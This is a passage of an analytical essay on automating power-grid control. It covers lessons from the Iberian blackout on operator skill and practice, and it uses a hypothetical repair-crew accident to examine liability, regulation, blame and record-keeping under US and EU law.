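| Until about 4:00 the next day | Spain's transmission grid came back in stages | Some generators failed to start | Had hours, and led the work |

No supervisor could have helped in the last 27 seconds. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, according to the panel's final report. The official European scale counts a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

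Operators had time to connect reactors in the ten minutes before 12:32, and the panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, the top of the usual European range, and Spain's rules allowed up to 435, so an operator who looked only at the voltage had no obvious reason to hurry.

The earlier warnings were clearer. EPRI found that voltage had been oversensitive all morning to changes in generation, to trade with neighbouring countries and to the operators' own actions. The engineer Janusz Bialek argued in slides for Cambridge's energy policy research group (EPRG, 2026) that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. Someone with time to study the morning's measurements might have concluded that the grid needed more reserve. Advocates hope to free operators for this kind of work, but it takes a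 good sense of how the grid normally responds, which critics fear operators would lose.

A controller could have connected the reactors without any such insight, but restoration was different. Power Magazine reports that several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from their own power stations failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. Voice communications failed at some distribution companies and generators, and some restarted areas were hard to keep stable.

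People had to do this work with very little practice. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process. The blackout therefore supports the advocates' argument about the seconds before the collapse and the critics' argument about the hours after it. A company that removed operators from routine work would still need them to restart the grid, though perhaps only once in their careers.

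### Practice, simulators and better alerts

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A grid company could similarly have each operator handle 20 of their 200 yearly faults without the software. On the earlier figures, a four-minute delay for 3,000 customers adds 12,000 customer-minutes of outage per fault. With ten operators and a million customers, this would add 2.4 minutes without power per customer per year. Chattanooga's automation saved about 50 minutes. If the company's automation saved as much, the company would give up about 5% of that benefit to keep a tenth of the operators' old practice.

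That seems a reasonable tradeoff, provided the operators work out their own plan before they see the software's, because approving a finished plan gives them little practice at diagnosis. The company would presumably choose calm days and simple faults, so the practice would keep operators familiar with the network but would not prepare them for the worst cases.

Simulators can supply some of those cases. Bainbridge says a simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a system, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate responses. Instructors can also simulate errors by the controller. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which such training helped people recognise the same errors later. Bainbridge thinks planting errors in the live system would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it.

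A simulator cannot include a fault that nobody has thought of. The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, so an operator trained on past European blackouts would not have practised it. To prepare operators for unforeseen faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies as well as fixed responses.

The European panel recommended joint restoration exercises at least every three years. At that minimum, an operator would take part in about ten over a 30-year career. This improves on a process that nobody has fully tested, but it is very little practice for such a complicated job.

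Better alerts could help direct supervisors' attention. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing problem by correcting for it. Suppose a controller keeps the voltage steady by connecting ten reactors one after another. The voltage looks normal until all ten are in use, then rises because the controller has none left to connect. An alert after the seventh, explaining that only three remain, would give the supervisor time to act. The panel's recommendation that operators see their reactive-power margins in real time has the same purpose.

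An alert can direct a supervisor's attention to a problem, but the supervisor still needs time to understand a complicated situation. Sterz and colleagues note that aids such as confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits. If the supervisor is to check the computer's explanations in detail, the computer has to decide by a method and at a pace that a person can follow, even where another method would work better, as Bainbridge pointed out. A company that bought a learned controller for its speed would then lose much of that advantage.

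### Replacing supervision with limits

Advocates can accept most of this and still argue that, if nobody can supervise a four-second switching sequence, the company should set strict limits on the controller instead of pretending that somebody supervises it. The controller could operate only listed switches, could never close one onto a section with a registered fault, and would stop when its measurements conflicted. NERC prefers operator approval, but approval from someone who can't judge the action adds little safety.

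Bainbridge partly agreed with the advocates. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

Whether people can supervise the grid depends largely on what happens when the controller reaches a limit and stops. Bainbridge distinguished processes that can shut down with little disruption from those that someone has to stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. A distribution feeder is more like the first kind, because if the controller stops halfway, a few thousand customers wait for a repair crew, but nobody has to take over within seconds. A transmission grid is more like the aircraft, because power keeps flowing while people work out what has happened. If a controller stopped there, operators who had not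 practised for months would have to handle its hardest cases.

Limits also depend on what their designers foresaw. For example, the automatic load shedding that could not stop the Iberian collapse was a fixed response designed mainly for a shortage of generation. People therefore still have to study what happens on the grid and revise the limits.

For feeders, the advocates seem to have the better argument. A company could drop the night-shift supervisor's nominal role in automatic switching if its controller stops safely and engineers review the records during the day. The argument is much weaker for transmission, because transmission companies need skilled people for slow emergencies and restoration. They would have to pay for regular practice even if no one supervised the controller minute by minute.

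### An experiment with working operators

Grid companies could compare the remedies with strict limits by randomly assigning operators to three groups for two years. The first group would continue to handle faults by hand, the second would only supervise an automatic controller, and the third would supervise but also handle some faults by hand and train on a simulator every month. Each group should include newcomers, because experienced operators may take longer than two years to lose their skills.

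Every six months, all three groups would face the same new emergencies on a simulator, including some in which the controller was wrong. Researchers would measure how long operators took to find the problem, how many wrong switches they operated and how long customers were without power. They could also pause the simulator and ask operators which lines were out of service, to measure awareness directly. They would then run the same emergencies with strict limits and no supervisor.

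The study would have to be far larger than the one in Vermont. If the time to take over typically varies by ten minutes from one operator to another, detecting an average difference of five minutes between two groups would require about 63 people in each group, or 189 for all three groups. Green Mountain Power had about eight operators available, so the researchers would need about two dozen companies of that size. Testing each operator on several emergencies would somewhat reduce the number of operators needed.

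If the operators with regular practice did about as well as those who still handled faults by hand, and caught errors that the limits let through, companies would have good reason to pay for the practice. If neither group of supervisors did better than the limits alone, the advocates would be right to drop the role. The time to respond should range from one minute to several hours across the emergencies, because supervisors may be useless when they have a minute and indispensable when they have hours.

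## Who answers for a decision no operator took

When someone gets hurt after an operator orders a switch closed, investigators start with the operator. If a controller closed the switch by itself, they have to answer four separate questions: what caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who pays, and who has to explain it. The answers can differ, since a company may owe compensation for an accident it took every reasonable care to avoid, and a person may help cause one without breaking any duty.

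### A repair crew on section two

A hypothetical case shows how the questions differ. On the four-section feeder described earlier, a tree has fallen on section two. The controller has opened switches A and B and restored supply to everyone else. A repair crew arrives, and its leader phones the supervisor on shift, who puts an electronic tag on section two to signal to the controller that people are working there. The crew tests the line and finds it dead. As the workers start to attach protective grounds, the cables that connect a line to earth, the controller closes switch A. One worker suffers severe burns.

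Investigators find that since the software supplier sent out an update a week earlier, the controller has obeyed tags on individual switches but ignored tags on a whole section. The utility installed the update without testing the tags. Months before, it had also dropped the requirement to set A and B to local control, which blocks remote commands, from its procedure. Resetting them by hand after each repair had slowed restoration. The supervisor followed the written procedure and had four seconds to see the planned switching on screen before A closed.

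The accident has several causes. It would not have happened if the supplier had written the update correctly, if the utility had tested it, or if A had been in local control. With the grounds already in place, the worker would probably have escaped serious injury. The supervisor could also have stopped the command, at least in theory. Listing the causes does not show who should have acted differently, so each party needs a closer look. In the United States, their positions would be roughly these:

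| Party | Part in the accident | Duty to prevent it | Likely to pay | Has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Dropped the local-control step and didn't test the update | Yes, as the worker's employer | Yes, through insurance and fines | To safety inspectors and the state regulator |
| Software supplier | Wrote the faulty update | Yes, under its contract and perhaps product law | Possibly, if the worker sues | To the utility, and to a court |
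| Supervisor | Placed a tag that didn't work and missed the four-second notice | To follow the procedure | Rarely | Usually before anyone else |
| State regulator | Never asked how the tags worked | To set and enforce rules for the utility | Almost never | To lawmakers and the public |

### The employer's duty to the crew

The clearest American duty comes from a binding workplace rule, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) *Electric power generation, transmission, and distribution*, which covers the operation and maintenance of power lines. In a letter about the rule, OSHA explains that the employer must make sure that every switch that could feed the line is open. The employer must also tag those switches and, if their design allows it, make them inoperable.

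OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, an online guide, covers automatic equipment. The system operator disables and tags devices such as reclosers, then sets remote-controlled switches to local control and tags those too. The crew tests the line and attaches the grounds only after these steps.

Because the utility in the example had removed the local-control step, it would probably be in breach of the rule even if the controller had never closed the switch. An inspector could therefore find a violation without understanding the software. The supplier's mistake does not excuse the employer, though it helps explain the injury.

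The utility might reply that its electronic tag did make the switch inoperable, because the controller would not move a tagged switch. That was true until the update. The argument is weak because the utility relied on the controller to enforce a restriction on itself. A switch in local control stays open whatever the software calculates. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI, and local control is a very simple one.

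OSHA's rule defines a system operator as a qualified employee, so a program can't fill the role. If no system operator is in charge of a line, the employer designates a member of the crew to do the operator's tasks. A company that took operators out of routine switching could use the same arrangement. The designated crew member would physically block the controller from operating the section, and only that person could restore its access.

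### Whether the reliability standards require a person

North America's reliability standards would not apply to this accident. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2008) describes the bulk electric system as equipment that generally runs at 100,000 volts or more, and generally excludes radial lines that only serve customers. Distribution feeders fall mostly under state regulators. But if the crew were working on a 230,000-volt transmission line, two standards would bear on whether the controller could act alone.

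NERC's *Transmission Operations*, standard TOP-001-6, requires a transmission company to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". The duty falls on the company, and the standard does not require a person to approve each action. It accepts the settings of automatically switched equipment as evidence that a company carried out its plan for an overload.

Other documents confirm that automatic action is lawful. The 2008 glossary includes automatic generation control. NERC (2014) proposed defining a remedial action scheme, the newer name for a special protection scheme, as one that detects predetermined conditions and corrects them automatically. Such a scheme can reconfigure the network. According to FERC, the regional reliability coordinator must review each scheme before the scheme enters service or its function changes. A planning body then evaluates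 it at least every five years to check that it still works and does not interfere with other schemes.

A learned controller fits the category of remedial action schemes poorly, because it may respond to conditions that nobody listed in advance. A company could therefore argue that its controller does not need the review. The less predictable system would then get less outside scrutiny, which would be a strange result. Regulators could prevent this by applying the review to any program that switches transmission equipment by itself.

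The other standard, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2), requires companies to fill their real-time operating positions with certified operators. Any breach counts as severe. A footnote allows uncertified personnel to do reliability-related tasks under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who "has ultimate responsibility" for those tasks.

The footnote doesn't mention software, which leaves two plausible readings. In the first, the controller is equipment, like automatic generation control, and the certified operator uses it to do the job. In the second, a program that takes over the decisions is doing the operator's tasks, and a desk with nobody at it is an unstaffed position. Under both readings, a controller can switch a line without approval, but the company must still staff the control room.

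Generator and distribution companies must obey an operating instruction from their transmission company unless it is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC currently defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. So although a controller could open its own company's switches, a neighbouring power station would apparently have no duty under this standard to obey its order. An operator would have to give that order, or the two companies would have to agree on automatic control by contract.

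NERC's white paper favors giving operators the final input, but the paper is not a binding standard. If a company breaks a standard, the company answers for the breach. NERC defines a penalty as a fine or other action against a "user, owner or operator" of the bulk power system, and "operator" there means a company, not the person on shift.

The standards require transmission companies to let their operators approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment. If the supplier's update counted as maintenance, the supervisor could have refused it on a stormy day. But being able to delay the update would not have helped the supervisor find the error in it.

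### The EU AI Act

If the accident happened in the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 might also apply. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce their outputs, and its introductory text excludes software that follows only rules written by people. The Act would therefore cover a controller that had learned its responses but not conventional FLISR, even if both closed the same switch with the same result.

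The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen describe safety components as those whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure. A controller that can energise a line while people are working on it seems to fit this description.

The worker's side has the better argument that this controller is a safety component, because it decides whether a tag blocks a switch, and that protects people directly. A supplier could argue that the controller is an operating tool instead. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect equipment or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. Restoring supply, by contrast, is part of running a grid.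 That argument would be stronger for a controller that didn't decide whether tags block switches.

Article 14 of the Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system has to achieve. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
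- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

The article does not require a person to approve each action. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent requirement for electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

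It does require oversight to be effective, which is doubtful in the example. The supervisor had a stop button but only four seconds, too little time to phone the crew and ask why the controller was about to close A. The supplier would do better to rely on another measure that Sharma and Pursiainen mention, a built-in constraint that the system can't override. A tag enforced by a separate device would be one.

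Under the Act, the supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the utility has to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The supplier also has to report serious incidents, within 15 days for a serious injury and 10 days for a death. Breaches can cost either company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

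None of these duties applies to the example yet. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. A controller put into service before that date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Grid equipment lasts a long time, so a utility could run such a controller outside these rules for years.

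### Who pays the injured worker

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it does not give the burned worker a claim for compensation. In the United States, workers' compensation insurance normally covers medical bills and part of the lost wages without requiring proof of fault. In exchange, most states bar the worker from suing the employer, with narrow exceptions. The worker can still sue other companies, so a lawyer would consider a claim against the supplier, although the utility's omission was at least as serious.

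The contract between the two companies may shift the cost again. Suppose a jury orders the supplier to pay $6 million, and the utility has agreed to reimburse the supplier for anything above $1 million. The utility would pay $5 million, although the worker could not have sued it. If the state regulator let the utility recover that money through its rates, customers would pay. The party that pays may therefore have neither caused the harm nor had the duty to prevent it.

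American courts have also disagreed about when software counts as a product. If it doesn't, the worker usually has to prove that the supplier was negligent, which is harder than showing that a product was defective.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats all software as a product, including AI, whether it runs on the utility's computers or in the supplier's cloud. It therefore covers conventional FLISR, which the AI Act leaves out. The old directive, from 1985, did not mention software. The new one applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

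The worker has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the injury, not that the supplier was careless. Even if the controller worked properly when it was sold, the supplier remains liable for defects in its own later updates and for failing to provide an update needed for safety. In the example, the claim would centre on the faulty update.

Proof should also become easier. Once the worker presents a plausible claim, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the supplier refuses. A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the worker shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This matters most for a learned controller, because even its developers might struggle to identify which part was wrong.

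The utility's failings don't reduce what the supplier owes the worker, though the supplier may be able to recover part of the money from the utility. If the utility had substantially modified the controller, for example by retraining it on its own records without the supplier's involvement, the utility could count as the controller's manufacturer.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the utility would need another legal basis to recover the cost of a damaged transformer. The directive also doesn't cover a controller installed in 2024, unless a later change was substantial enough to make it a new product.

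### Whether anyone deserves the blame

The law can make someone pay compensation even when no individual seems to have done wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that compensation does not solve the problem created by machines that learn. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict its behaviour and had some control over it. The manufacturer answers for a defect, and the user for misuse. But a machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can still predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of what they do.

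The repair-crew case as described has no such gap, because the supplier's programmers made an ordinary mistake, the utility skipped an ordinary test, and managers removed a known safeguard to save time.

The case is harder if nobody wrote the rule that the controller followed. Suppose the controller trained on years of the utility's records, in which operators often forgot to remove tags after a crew had left. It learned that tags more than three hours old could usually be ignored, so it closed switch A during a long repair. The tests did not reveal this rule because every test repair was short.

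The usual reply to Matthias is that the company remains responsible whatever tool it uses. The utility did not need to predict this particular error, because it knew it was giving control of switches near its workers to a program it could not fully predict, and it could have locked those switches. Similarly, the law has long required people who keep dangerous animals, such as tigers, to pay for the injuries they cause, even if the owner did not foresee the attack.

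This reply works for duty and payment, but Matthias could accept that and still say that blame is different. The manager who approved the controller and the supplier's staff may all have relied on tests that any careful engineer would have accepted. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as sometimes happens when a bridge collapses or a medicine has an unexpected side effect. There would then be a gap, but it would be smaller than Matthias suggested and not unique to machines that learn.

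Holding the company responsible can also be inadequate, because a fine that customers eventually pay may not change anyone's behaviour. It would help if the utility named a manager to decide, and sign off on, which switches the controller may operate. That manager could fairly answer for the permission, even without being able to predict each action.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried instead that people would blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it. Two of her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on errors by the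 operators or pilots, although the design of the automation had helped confuse them.

The supervisor on shift is in this position. The log shows the supervisor's name, the four-second notice and no objection. A spokesperson for the utility could truthfully say that a trained employee was supervising the controller and didn't intervene, but the public would get the wrong idea of what happened.

The certification footnote could make this worse on the transmission grid. If a company treated its controller like an uncertified assistant, the certified operator would have "ultimate responsibility" for actions that took seconds and nobody in the room chose. The footnote depends on the operator being able to supervise the assistant directly, so companies should not extend it to software that the operator can't supervise that way.

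A supervisor can still be at fault when a machine was involved. Suppose the utility had kept the local-control step and the supervisor had skipped it to finish sooner. Blame would then be fair, because the supervisor would have had the time, the knowledge and a clear instruction. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by asking whether another trained person, with the same screen and the same four seconds, would have stopped the command.

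The company's legal responsibility does not settle this either, because a utility can pay compensation and still dismiss the supervisor. Matthias's and Elish's arguments are compatible, since an organisation that can't find anyone who chose the harmful action may blame whoever was on duty.

### Records that let someone reconstruct the decision

Whether investigators blame the right person depends heavily on what the utility and the supplier have kept. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* lists what engineers need in order to reconstruct an AI agent's decision and assign responsibility for it. Applied to the repair crew, the list looks like this:

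| Record or arrangement | What it would show about the accident |
|---|---|
| Traceable use of tools | Which program sent the command to close A, and which data it had read |
| Logs that reveal tampering | Whether anyone edited the history after the worker was hurt |
| Numbered versions of policies | Which update and which switching rules were in force |
| Documented changes to memory or knowledge | When the controller began to disregard old tags |
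| A defined way for people to override | What the supervisor could have pressed, and how long the option lasted |
| Clear boundaries of responsibility | Who had to test the tags after an update |

The last two rows describe arrangements that a company has to make before an accident. If the contract does not specify who tests the tags, even the most detailed log can't show who was responsible for testing them.

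The review also distinguishes an explanation that someone can test from a story that only makes an outcome sound reasonable. A sentence from the controller such as "closed A because the fault had cleared" may not give the real reason. Engineers could test it by running the same version of the software on the same measurements and changing only the age of the tag. If the controller closes A with a four-hour-old tag but not with a new one, they have found the cause. They can run this test only if the supplier has kept the old version.

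It would also be sensible to keep logs for at least as long as someone can sue. Under the AI Act, companies must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to start a claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. A supplier that deleted its logs after six months might destroy the evidence in most of these cases before the claim arrived. For its rule on certified operators, NERC requires companies to keep their evidence for three years or back to the last audit, whichever is longer.

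### What New York's utilities have to report

Records help after an accident, but regulators also want to know beforehand where companies use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to require utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utilities must explain how they use AI and what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, in mid-November.

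The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools also bring risks. Dennis DiBari, of the state's Department of Public Service, described the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that had not existed a few years ago. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls the exercise an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. But the companies describe their own systems, so the commission will learn what they know and choose to report.

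The reports should still show which utilities use AI to manage outages, and whether they are moving from forecasting towards control. Comparing reports six months apart could reveal a change that no single company had announced. If the reports name suppliers, the commission could also see whether several utilities depend on the same one, in which case a single bad update could affect them all.

The reports would probably not have prevented the repair-crew accident. The utility's report might have listed a machine-learning tool for restoring supply and described it accurately, but a faulty update a week before the accident would have come after one report and before the next. An inventory also doesn't show how often a controller makes mistakes, or how many seconds a supervisor has to stop it. And if the commission's definition of AI leaves out rules written by engineers, the reports could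 omit conventional FLISR, which can raise the same questions about a switch that no operator ordered closed.

In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar review that would go further. According to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*, they want utilities to report each system's purpose and level of human oversight, and want the review to include storm response, grid operations and outside suppliers.

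The level of oversight is an important addition, but a utility could answer "a human supervises the system" and reveal very little. It would be harder to give a vague answer if the regulator asked for numbers: how many switching actions the software took without approval, how many of those actions people stopped or reversed, and how long they had to do it. The regulator could also ask what physically prevents the controller from energising a line where a crew is working.

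### What a first case would settle

A regulator could settle some of this before any court does. If OSHA penalised the utility and the utility appealed, the ruling could decide whether a tag in the controller's own software makes a switch "inoperable". That ruling would affect every American utility that lets software switch lines automatically. If a software tag was not enough, each of them would need a lock that works independently of the controller.

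A worker's lawsuit against the supplier would test who bears the cost of a bad update. In Europe, it would show how readily courts presume that complex software was defective. In the United States, it could show whether a particular state treats a grid controller as a product. Either ruling would bind courts only within its own legal system, and a private settlement would leave the question open.

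NERC could decide whether a transmission grid controller that makes an operator's decisions is equipment or is doing the operator's job. It could amend the footnote, without waiting for an accident, to say when, if ever, a certified operator answers for software. A European authority will eventually have to decide whether restoring supply is a safety function and whether a stop button that works for four seconds counts as effective oversight, but it can't do so under the high-risk rules until December 2027.

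If the first case involves a faulty update and a missing lock, the court can apply familiar ideas about defective products and careless employers. Its ruling would do little to settle who is responsible when a controller has learned to ignore old tags after everyone tested it with reasonable care. Ordinary mistakes are probably much more common, so it may be years before a court has to decide the kind of case Matthias had in mind.
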